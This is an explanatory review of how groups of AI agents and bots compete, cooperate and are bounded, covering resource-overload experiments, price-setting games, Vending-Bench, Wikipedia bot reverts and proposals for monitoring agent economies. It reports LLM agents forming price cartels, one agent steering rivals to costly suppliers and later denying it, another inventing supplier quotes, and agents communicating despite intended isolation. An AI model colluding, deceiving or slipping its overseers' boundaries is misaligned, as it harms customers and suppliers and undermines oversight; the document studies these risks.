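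The experiment consisted of 43 runs with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. Agents knew both numbers and saw recent demand, but couldn't communicate with each other. With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Four agents that each decided by tossing a coin would overload it in 31.25 per cent of rounds. The larger models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have replaced. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs differed in more than model size, so the gap between large and small models is uncertain.

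Agents' personality prompts greatly affected how often they overloaded the system. With a capacity of one, three cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds and three optimistic ones in 89 per cent. Overload can be this frequent even when agents don't influence each other. Three agents that each independently requested the resource 80 per cent of the time would overload it in about 90 per cent of rounds.

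### Two meanings of "tribe"

The "tribes" that Mori and Johnson report among their agents are statistical categories. After the experiment, the researchers sorted 154 agents from all the runs into three types according to how they had behaved. The most common type requested the resource about 85 per cent of the time and rarely got it. Mori and Johnson write that the tribes emerged among the agents and made them behave less intelligently, but two agents in the same tribe might never have met. The categories describe behaviour that accompanied overload and don't show that groups caused it.

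A month later, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reported that tribes can reduce overload. Most of that experiment used seven agents on six very small language models, such as GPT-2, and capacities from one to six. The agents didn't know the capacity or how many others there were. Each decision had three steps:

1. The model read the recent demand figures and gave a probability for each possible next figure.
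2. A separate program added up the probabilities of all the figures that were within capacity.
3. The agent followed or opposed this forecast according to its disposition, a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose the model puts the chance of spare capacity at 20 per cent. An agent with a disposition of 1 then requests the resource with a probability of 20 per cent, and an agent with a disposition of 0 does so with a probability of 80 per cent. When learning was on, dispositions changed over time. When tribes were on, agents with similar dispositions joined together, stayed while their group did well and otherwise moved to another. Johnson switched these features on and off as follows:

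| Different models | Learning | Tribes | Overload when capacity was scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Lowest |
| Off | On | Off | Highest |
| On | Off | Off | In between |
| On | On | Off | High |
| On | On | On | Lower than without tribes |

With 15 agents, adding tribes reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was capacity for 40 per cent of them, but raised it by 8.9 points when there was capacity for two thirds. The effect reversed at a capacity of about half the population.

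The reason is how much demand swings from round to round. If each tribe acts as a block and the blocks choose independently, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squares of their sizes. Seven agents acting together give 7² = 49. The experiment usually produced two tribes of three and one lone agent, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. Seven independent agents give only 7. When capacity is scarce, large swings cause overloads, so tribes do better than one big herd but worse than independent agents. When capacity is ample, the tribes are too small to use all of it, and Johnson found that demand still varied more than it had to.

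The two papers are therefore compatible. Mori and Johnson compared LLM agents with coin-tossers and found that the LLM agents did worse. Johnson compared similar LLM agents with and without a rule that formed tribes, and found that the rule helped under scarcity. Even with tribes, those agents still overloaded a scarce resource more often than the simplest population did. The rule was part of a program outside the language models, so the tribes did not form by themselves.

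The simplest agents had an advantage because they were built to request the resource at the right rate, with a probability of exactly *C*/*N*, whereas the others had to guess from past demand. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give all the cars the same cheap software. That advice works if the software makes each car request a station two sevenths of the time, but the results could be much worse if it uses a less suitable probability.

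Johnson also reports that some agents profited while the system failed. With a capacity of one and tribes switched on, the system was overloaded 91.5 per cent of the time, yet agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of the time. Agents win an overloaded round by holding back, so most of these wins must have gone to agents that correctly expected a crowd, stayed away and did not get the resource.

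### One queue or two

Neither paper divides the resource, but a small calculation shows what might happen if it were divided. Suppose four agents either share a capacity of two or split into two pairs with a capacity of one each. The table gives the average number of requests above capacity per round, adding the two pairs together in the second case, if each agent makes a request half the time.

| How agents choose | One pool of four | Two pairs |
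|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Exactly like everyone in their pool | 1 | 1 |

Separating independent agents makes things worse, because one pair can't use the slot that the other leaves empty. Separating agents that act as a herd doesn't change the average overload, but it can spread the overloads out. All capacity is overloaded at once half the time in the single pool, but only a quarter of the time in the pairs if the two pairs choose independently. Copies of the same model with the same information may not choose independently.

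A 2004 model linked competitors in a different way. Gourley, Choe and colleagues, in *Dynamical interplay between local connectivity and global competition in a networked population*, simulated 101 agents that all competed for one resource. Each agent had two fixed rules for deciding whether to request it, based on recent outcomes. If a neighbour had a rule with a better record, the agent used that rule instead. The links therefore let agents share successful strategies without changing whom they competed against.

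With room for 50 agents, adding links lowered the average success rate until each agent had about ten links, after which the rate levelled off. The first few links also widened the gap between successful and unsuccessful agents.

When the resource had room for 95 agents, a few links between agents raised average success above 75 per cent. Without links, about a quarter of the agents never requested the resource because both of their rules were to hold back, so some 20 places stayed empty. Links gave some of these agents a better rule. But once agents had more than about two links each, too many of them requested the resource. With very many links, every agent could use the same best rules. Demand then swung between the whole population and half of it, and average success fell to about 25 per cent.

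Gourley and colleagues' result fits the later experiments, in which a feature that hurts under scarcity can help when there is plenty. It also suggests that an operator who can't divide a resource could still limit how much the agents learn from each other about when to use it. However, the simulated agents only chose between fixed rules, whereas LLM agents could use the same links to agree to take turns.

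### Talking about jobs and fish

Hansen and colleagues tested whether talking helps agents avoid choosing the same job. Their agents spent energy on every token they generated, earned energy by solving jobs, and shut down when they ran out. If several agents solved the same job, they split the reward. Before choosing a job, agents could recommend jobs to each other. The table shows how many times per run agents chose the same job.

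| Version | Told to maximise own energy | Told to maximise the group's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with discussion | 12.8 | 8.6 |
| No discussion | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| Discussion, but no extra charge for larger models | 19.2 | 20.0 |

Discussion probably prevented fewer collisions than the first two rows suggest. Hansen and colleagues interpret those rows as evidence that it prevented many, but discussion also used energy, so without it more agents stayed active and could get in each other's way. In the last row, every agent was active for the whole run, and collisions were nearly as common as without discussion. That may be because more agents were active or, as the researchers suggest, because agents with plenty of energy gave less priority to avoiding collisions.

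What agents tell each other may matter more than whether they talk. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which six identical agents ran fishing companies on one ocean for 35 rounds, each trying to catch as much as possible. In one version, agents told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, each agent also described how it would respond to changing conditions, for example that it would fish less if others did too. A program running beside each agent combined the neighbours' statements and adjusted the information the agent used in its next decision.

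Both groups overfished at first and reduced the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The table shows what happened by the end.

| | Shared decisions and reasons | Also shared conditional plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fish population | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

In the first version, some agents held back while others fished more, so the stock never recovered. In the second, the agents slowed down at about the same time. The result is plausible, because restraint works better when others join in, but the evidence is weak. Chopra is promoting the protocol and doesn't name the model or say how many runs the figures come from. The extra program also adjusted each agent's information as well as passing on messages, so some of the benefit could come from those adjustments.

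The fishing companies remained linked and shared the same ocean in both versions. If each had its own pond, it would bear all the losses from its own overfishing and have a stronger reason to stop. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents, which did not use language models, learned by trial and error to collect apples that grew back only if other apples remained nearby. They could also temporarily disable a rival. Where walls made an area easy to guard, some agents learned to keep others out. They could then harvest the area sustainably, but the apples were shared less equally.

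### Sellers in one market

Cooperation among agents in a market can hurt everyone else. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents watched a public list of prices and matched each other's prices to the penny.

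Anthropic considers this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Identical sellers in fierce competition would also end up charging the same price, though it would be close to what the goods cost them. Anthropic doesn't say how far above the wholesale price the agents settled, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The experiment does show that closing a private channel still leaves the agents linked through the public price list. Hiding that list might do more to prevent collusion, but customers need to see prices.

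Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that LLM agents need to see what each of the others does to cooperate. In one of their games, each agent chose a quantity, and everyone's payoff per unit fell as the total rose. Two agents began at 5 units each, where neither could gain by changing alone. Within five rounds, both cut back to 3.75, which raised their payoffs from 25 to about 28 each.

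When the researchers then made one agent's opponent raise its quantity to 5.6, the agent raised its own to 5. After the opponent dropped to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. It retaliated once, by less than the provocation, and stopped as soon as its opponent backed down, so the exchange didn't escalate.

In groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they saw each agent's choice but acted erratically when they saw only the total. They could work out their own payoffs from the total, so the individual choices mattered for some other reason. Yao and colleagues think that the agents care about fairness, which they can't judge without knowing who did what. By contrast, people in Apesteguia and colleagues' markets competed harder when they could see what their direct rivals produced and earned.

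The second game was a lottery contest of the kind described earlier. Two agents competed for a prize worth 2, and theory predicts that each will bid 0.5. In one run, the agents soon lowered their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. But their instructions explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and told them to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. This is good evidence that LLM agents can carry out such a plan, but not that they would come up with it on their own.

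### A vending machine alone and among rivals

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has them run the same kind of business with and without competitors. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest. Its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. In the shared version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents have machines at the same location. Andon Labs, quoted in Futurism, says this "leads to price wars and tough strategy decisions".

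Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of a boundary, because agents in the shared market also compete for the same customers, can email each other and have rivals to beat. Some misconduct is possible only in the shared market. Futurism reports that in one run, a Claude agent organised a price cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

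Other misconduct doesn't require a rival seller. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers to negotiate better prices. An agent running the only vending machine could do that just as easily, so separating sellers wouldn't stop them from deceiving suppliers and customers.

Behaviour has also varied between models and hasn't steadily improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than its predecessors, and earned less both alone and in the shared market. Less than two weeks later, in June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. An operator can't assume that the next version of a model will behave like the last one in the same market.

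The most recent test put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same simulated street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices once they learned that they would be competing. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol then proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14.

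Suppose every customer on the street buys from the cheapest machine, and the three sellers split customers equally when their prices match. If all three charge $2.15, each earns 65 cents from a third of the customers, an average of about 22 cents across all customers. If Sol cut its price by one cent, it could earn 64 cents from every customer, nearly three times as much. The others would then have to undercut Sol or lose their sales, which could start a price war.

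TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate US competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

When a seller breaks a price agreement, the other sellers lose but customers pay less. A test that rewarded agents for keeping their promises to each other would therefore favour stable cartels. Giving each machine its own street would prevent both cartels and price wars, but each seller could then charge a high price without needing an agreement. Customers would do better with a boundary that stops sellers from coordinating but keeps them competing for the same buyers. Closing the sellers' private channel in Anthropic's game may not have been enough to create such a boundary.

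## Deployed agents and proposals for their boundaries

Wikipedia's editing bots and the software that sets petrol prices have been in use outside the laboratory for years. Most of the bots that looked hostile in Wikipedia's logs were doing routine maintenance. Rival German petrol stations competed less once both had adopted pricing software.

### Bots in thirteen language editions

Volunteers write Wikipedia's bots to do repetitive jobs, such as checking spelling and undoing vandalism. Each language edition has its own articles and rules, so their bots form partly separate populations. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues compared 13 editions over roughly their first ten years, starting in 2001. They counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of an article.

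The table covers reverts of bots by other bots and, in the last row, of people by other people.

| Editors | Reverts per editor | Reverts per 1,000 edits | Pairs that returned at least one revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots, English | 105 | 2 | 46% |
| Bots, German | 24 | 4 | 43% |
| Bots, Portuguese | 185 | 6 | 57% |
| Bots, Arabic | 162 | 11 | 60% |
| People, English | 3 | 79 | 9% |

The average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people three times. But bots make far more edits, and per edit, people reverted each other roughly 40 times as often as bots did.

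Bots on the Portuguese Wikipedia reverted each other almost eight times as often as bots on the German one, but they also made many more edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues write that the difference disappears after adjusting for the number of edits, but by the rounded figures in the table it shrinks to about one and a half times.

In smaller editions, the reverts between two bots were more evenly balanced. Bots also did a larger share of the editing there, so they came across each other's work more often. That could explain the difference, even if small pools don't themselves breed conflict.

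The same bots made most of the reverts in all 13 language editions, and most of the disagreements involved bots that maintained links between editions. At the time, every edition kept its own list of links to the matching articles in other languages. If someone renamed an English article, bots had to update the links in every other edition. Language therefore separated the articles but not the bots' interactions, so the 13 editions don't provide 13 independent observations.

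### Reverts that were not fights

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that these Wikipedia bots were fighting. They examined 561,936 reverts between bots in articles across seven editions and investigated what the reverts were meant to do.

One supposed fight between two bots began in February 2009, when an editor changed the punctuation in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot called Xqbot then updated a page that redirected readers to the article. Seven months later, another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot restored the old redirect. DarknessBot had technically reverted Xqbot, but both bots were using the same code to update the redirect after an editor changed the title.

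Fixing redirects and links between editions accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that genuine conflict between bots made up at most 4 per cent of all reverts, and more likely about 0.5 per cent.

The two studies also measured retaliation differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time across all the articles they edited. Geiger and Halfaker counted a revert as answered only if the other bot reverted back on the same article, and found that 93.9 per cent went unanswered. If one bot corrects another's link in the article on Estonia, and a month later the second corrects the first's link in the article on Niels Bohr, Tsvetkova and colleagues would count a returned revert, although neither bot has responded to the other.

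Timing only partly distinguishes conflicts between bots from routine maintenance. Conflicts usually produced reverts within minutes or days, while most maintenance undid edits that were months or years old. Geiger and Halfaker selected reverts that happened within 180 days and belonged to a series between the same two bots on the same page. Of the about 30,600 reverts that remained, nine in ten were still routine.

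The researchers identified the rest mainly from the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits. These can be wrong. Cyberbot II, for example, reported that it was rescuing a source when a bug was making it delete part of the reference. Investigators need the same caution when reading LLM agents' logs, because an agent's account of what it did may be false. Geiger and Halfaker had another advantage over outsiders because both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years. Halfaker also worked for the foundation that runs the site, which could have made him more sympathetic to its rules, but the two published their data and code for others to check.

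Even the genuine fights were not competitive escalation. In July 2016, Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT reverted each other 41 times in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. AnomieBOT kept repairing a reference that Cyberbot II kept breaking, and neither responded with anything more forceful. Taha Yasseri, one of Tsvetkova's co-authors, points out in the Oxford Internet Institute interview *our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that the bots were not competing and all worked towards the same goal. Their record is therefore a poor guide to how agents would behave when competing for the same prize.

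More sharing eventually removed the main cause of these reverts. In 2013, a central database called Wikidata took over the links between editions, so editions no longer needed their own lists. A bot called Addbot deleted the old lists and reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on the English edition in 20 days. Addbot's owner had announced the job in advance and obtained approval for it, though it would look like an enormous attack to anyone who only counted reverts. Reverts between bots have fallen sharply since then.

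### When both petrol stations have the software

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations competing for customers in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Many of these changes occurred around the time the software became available.

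A station might adopt the software when local competition was already changing, which could make a simple comparison of stations with and without it misleading. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. Headquarters is less likely than a local manager to be responding to conditions in one town. This method works only if headquarters didn't make another change at the same time that also raised margins.

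The table gives the results from an earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors.

| Market | Who adopted | Change in margins |
|---|---|---|
| A single station | That station | No increase |
| Two rival stations | One of them | None |
| Two rival stations | Both | Up 28% |
| All markets with competition | Any station | Up 9% |

The software raised margins only where stations faced competition, and in two-station markets only when both stations had it. Better demand forecasts should help a station with or without rivals, so the software probably raised margins by softening competition. A margin is what a station earns above its costs, so a 28 per cent higher margin raises the pump price by much less than 28 per cent. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, the increase adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.6 per cent of the price.

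Margins alone can't show how the competition softened. Each program may have learned that its rival would quickly match a price cut, which would make cuts pointless even without an agreement. LLM sellers in Anthropic's pricing game likewise matched public prices after losing their private channel. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility that rivals that buy software from the same supplier may coordinate through it.

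The right boundary depends on which explanation is correct. Requiring rivals to use different suppliers could break the connection between them if they coordinate through a common supplier, but it would make little difference if they coordinate by watching each other's prices. The petrol study compares markets by who adopted the software, not by who supplied it or what it could observe, so a regulator can't determine from it which boundary would work.

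### Intended and actual isolation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* report that agents communicated with each other during an evaluation even though OpenAI had tried to keep them isolated. An operator who divides agents into pools therefore can't assume that the pools are separate.

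Unintended links become more likely as the number of agents grows. Twelve agents in four pools of three form 54 pairs that a boundary is supposed to keep apart. If each pair had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way to communicate, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent. A hundred agents in pools of five form 4,750 such pairs, and the chance would be over 99 per cent. This calculation is crude because it treats the pairs as independent, when a single flaw in shared equipment could connect every pool at once.

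The damage from a leak depends on what the pools are for. If an operator has several pools check the same work, one pool can pass its mistake to another, and the two will seem to agree independently. If the operator is running an experiment, twenty pools may no longer supply twenty independent observations. Even a leak that carries only information could spread strategies, since agents can copy what they learn. An operator could look for leaks by giving one pool a harmless piece of invented information and checking whether it turns up in another. If it does, the boundary has failed, but the test could miss a leak that didn't happen to carry that information.

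### Sealed and permeable economies

Some proposals concern the boundary between agents and the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of digital markets where AI agents trade with each other. Such an economy is permeable if events inside it affect the world outside, or vice versa, and impermeable if neither affects the other. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to develop if there is no deliberate planning.

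Their main worry is that a crisis among agents could spread to people. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers think automated trading triggered. As partial protection, they suggest that agents could pay each other in a separate currency that can be exchanged for ordinary money only within limits. This would mainly divide the interaction layer, since losses on one side would have less effect on the other. It would also divide part of the shared stake, because agents couldn't freely use their currency to outbid people. Agents on both sides could still observe and copy each other.

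Suppose agents hold credits worth €100 million, and their owners can exchange at most €1 million a day. If the credits begin to lose value, owners can withdraw only 1 per cent on the first day, which gives regulators time to respond. But if the credits lose half their value, the owners still lose about €50 million. Exchange limits also can't stop an agent from causing harm outside the sandbox without exchanging currency, for example by cancelling a company's deliveries.

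Sealing an agent economy would stop exploitation among its agents from spreading outside, but would not reduce it. In the evolutionary models, agents in small sealed pools can gain by harming their neighbours, although that prediction depends on successful strategies spreading within each pool. Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless, because its agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to be of value. They suggest full isolation mainly for testing agents before they are used in risky sectors.

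They also warn against "walled gardens", where agents can't deal with those on other platforms, and recommend common standards that would let agents find each other and trade across platforms. This is compatible with a separate currency, because open communication and limits on exchange apply to different layers. Still, open communication can spread panic, since agents that read the same alarming news might all try to sell at once, even if each can sell only a little.

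Boundaries could also run between groups of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using different currencies for different communities or purposes, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread to the others. They cite research in which networks divided into communities favoured cooperation. But theory suggests that cooperation also needs sparse ties between communities, so preventing all exchange between currencies could be a mistake.

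No single company can create these boundaries. If one company restricts its agents while its competitors' agents trade freely with everyone, the agent economy as a whole remains permeable, and the company may lose customers to competitors whose agents can do more.

Tomašev and colleagues propose pilots of small agent economies, for tasks such as running a university campus's energy grid or allocating water in a farming district, but do not report on any. Early studies of currencies used by human communities found some benefits for local participation, but they are weak evidence of how software agents would behave. A useful pilot would give the same agents strict exchange limits in one trial and loose limits in another, and measure how much useful trade was lost and how far failures spread.

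### Watching the network

Hammond and colleagues treat the pattern of connections among agents as a risk in itself. An error can pass from one agent to the next, and a few new links can change how the whole network behaves. Agents built on the same model can also fail together even if they never interact. Hammond and colleagues recommend monitoring networks of agents, among other measures.

Monitoring gives an overseer more information without dividing any of the four layers, so the overseer can leave useful cooperation alone and cut links only when trouble starts. But the overseer has to act quickly. In the arms-race example, effort in the group of twelve eventually doubled every 1.2 units of time, so it would rise about 32-fold if the overseer took six units to respond.

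Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose oversight in three stages. Programs would watch the market and flag possible fraud or instability. Other automated systems could then freeze an account or a transaction while they gathered evidence, and people would decide the most difficult or serious cases. A freeze temporarily partitions the interaction layer around one agent. It would stop that agent from causing further harm, but would also interrupt any honest work that depended on the agent.

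If such a system had monitored Wikipedia and flagged every revert that met Geiger and Halfaker's conditions on repetition and timing, about nine in ten of its flags would have been wrong. If it had also frozen the bots involved, most of the work it stopped would have been maintenance. False alarms could be less common in a market, where a monitor can also track money, but Tomašev and colleagues' proposal does not test this.

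### Rules and reputation in a shared system

Wikipedia limits what its bots can do to one another without separating them. Since 2004, the English edition has had a Bot Approvals Group that considers each task before a bot may edit articles. Owners must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. Bots must also usually wait ten seconds between edits. The main drawback of these rules is delay, since the group has to consider even harmless experiments before they run on articles.

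Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every genuine conflict between bots that Geiger and Halfaker found, though some took a long time. Mathbot wrote links in a form that FrescoBot kept shortening, and the two bots undid each other's edits for over two years before anyone noticed. The study also had no Wikipedia edition without bot rules for comparison, so the rules have had years of practical use but no controlled test. They also govern bot owners who mostly want the same encyclopedia, and might work less well for rival sellers.

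Tomašev and colleagues propose a reputation system for agents whose owners don't know each other. A marketplace could give an agent a digitally signed certificate that records a completed sale. The agent would show the certificate to its next buyer, which could check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace. Regulators could withdraw certificates from agents that broke the rules.

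A reputation system adds links to the information layer and lets agents choose whom to deal with in the interaction layer. It could stop a dishonest agent from moving on to new victims who know nothing about its past. In the human experiments, cooperation rose when bots helped people break links with defectors, which suggests that choosing partners can work. But honest newcomers without a record may struggle to find a first partner and could lose chances to cooperate and learn. Owners with bad records might also start again under a new name or create many identities. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some activities could require proof that an account belongs to a unique person.

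Tomašev and colleagues also propose cryptographic methods that let an agent prove, for example, that it has enough money without showing its budget. Some of these methods make it difficult to link an agent's dealings over time, which protects its user but also hides repeated cheating. An issuer could still certify an agent's record without revealing its name, if the issuer could keep track of the agent's behaviour. In a market, a system that recorded customers' complaints would be less likely to strengthen price cartels than one that recorded only sellers' opinions of each other. These certificates are still a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues don't report a trial of their effect on cooperation among agents.

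People who share a system sometimes settle a dispute by dividing a small part of it. Mathbot also maintained lists of mathematics articles that linked to pages in ways English Wikipedia discourages. Other bots kept correcting the links, and Mathbot kept changing them back. Mathematics editors found the original links useful for organising their work, while other editors wanted the usual rules to apply everywhere. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the rules in the public lists and keep separate lists in the mathematics editors' own work area.
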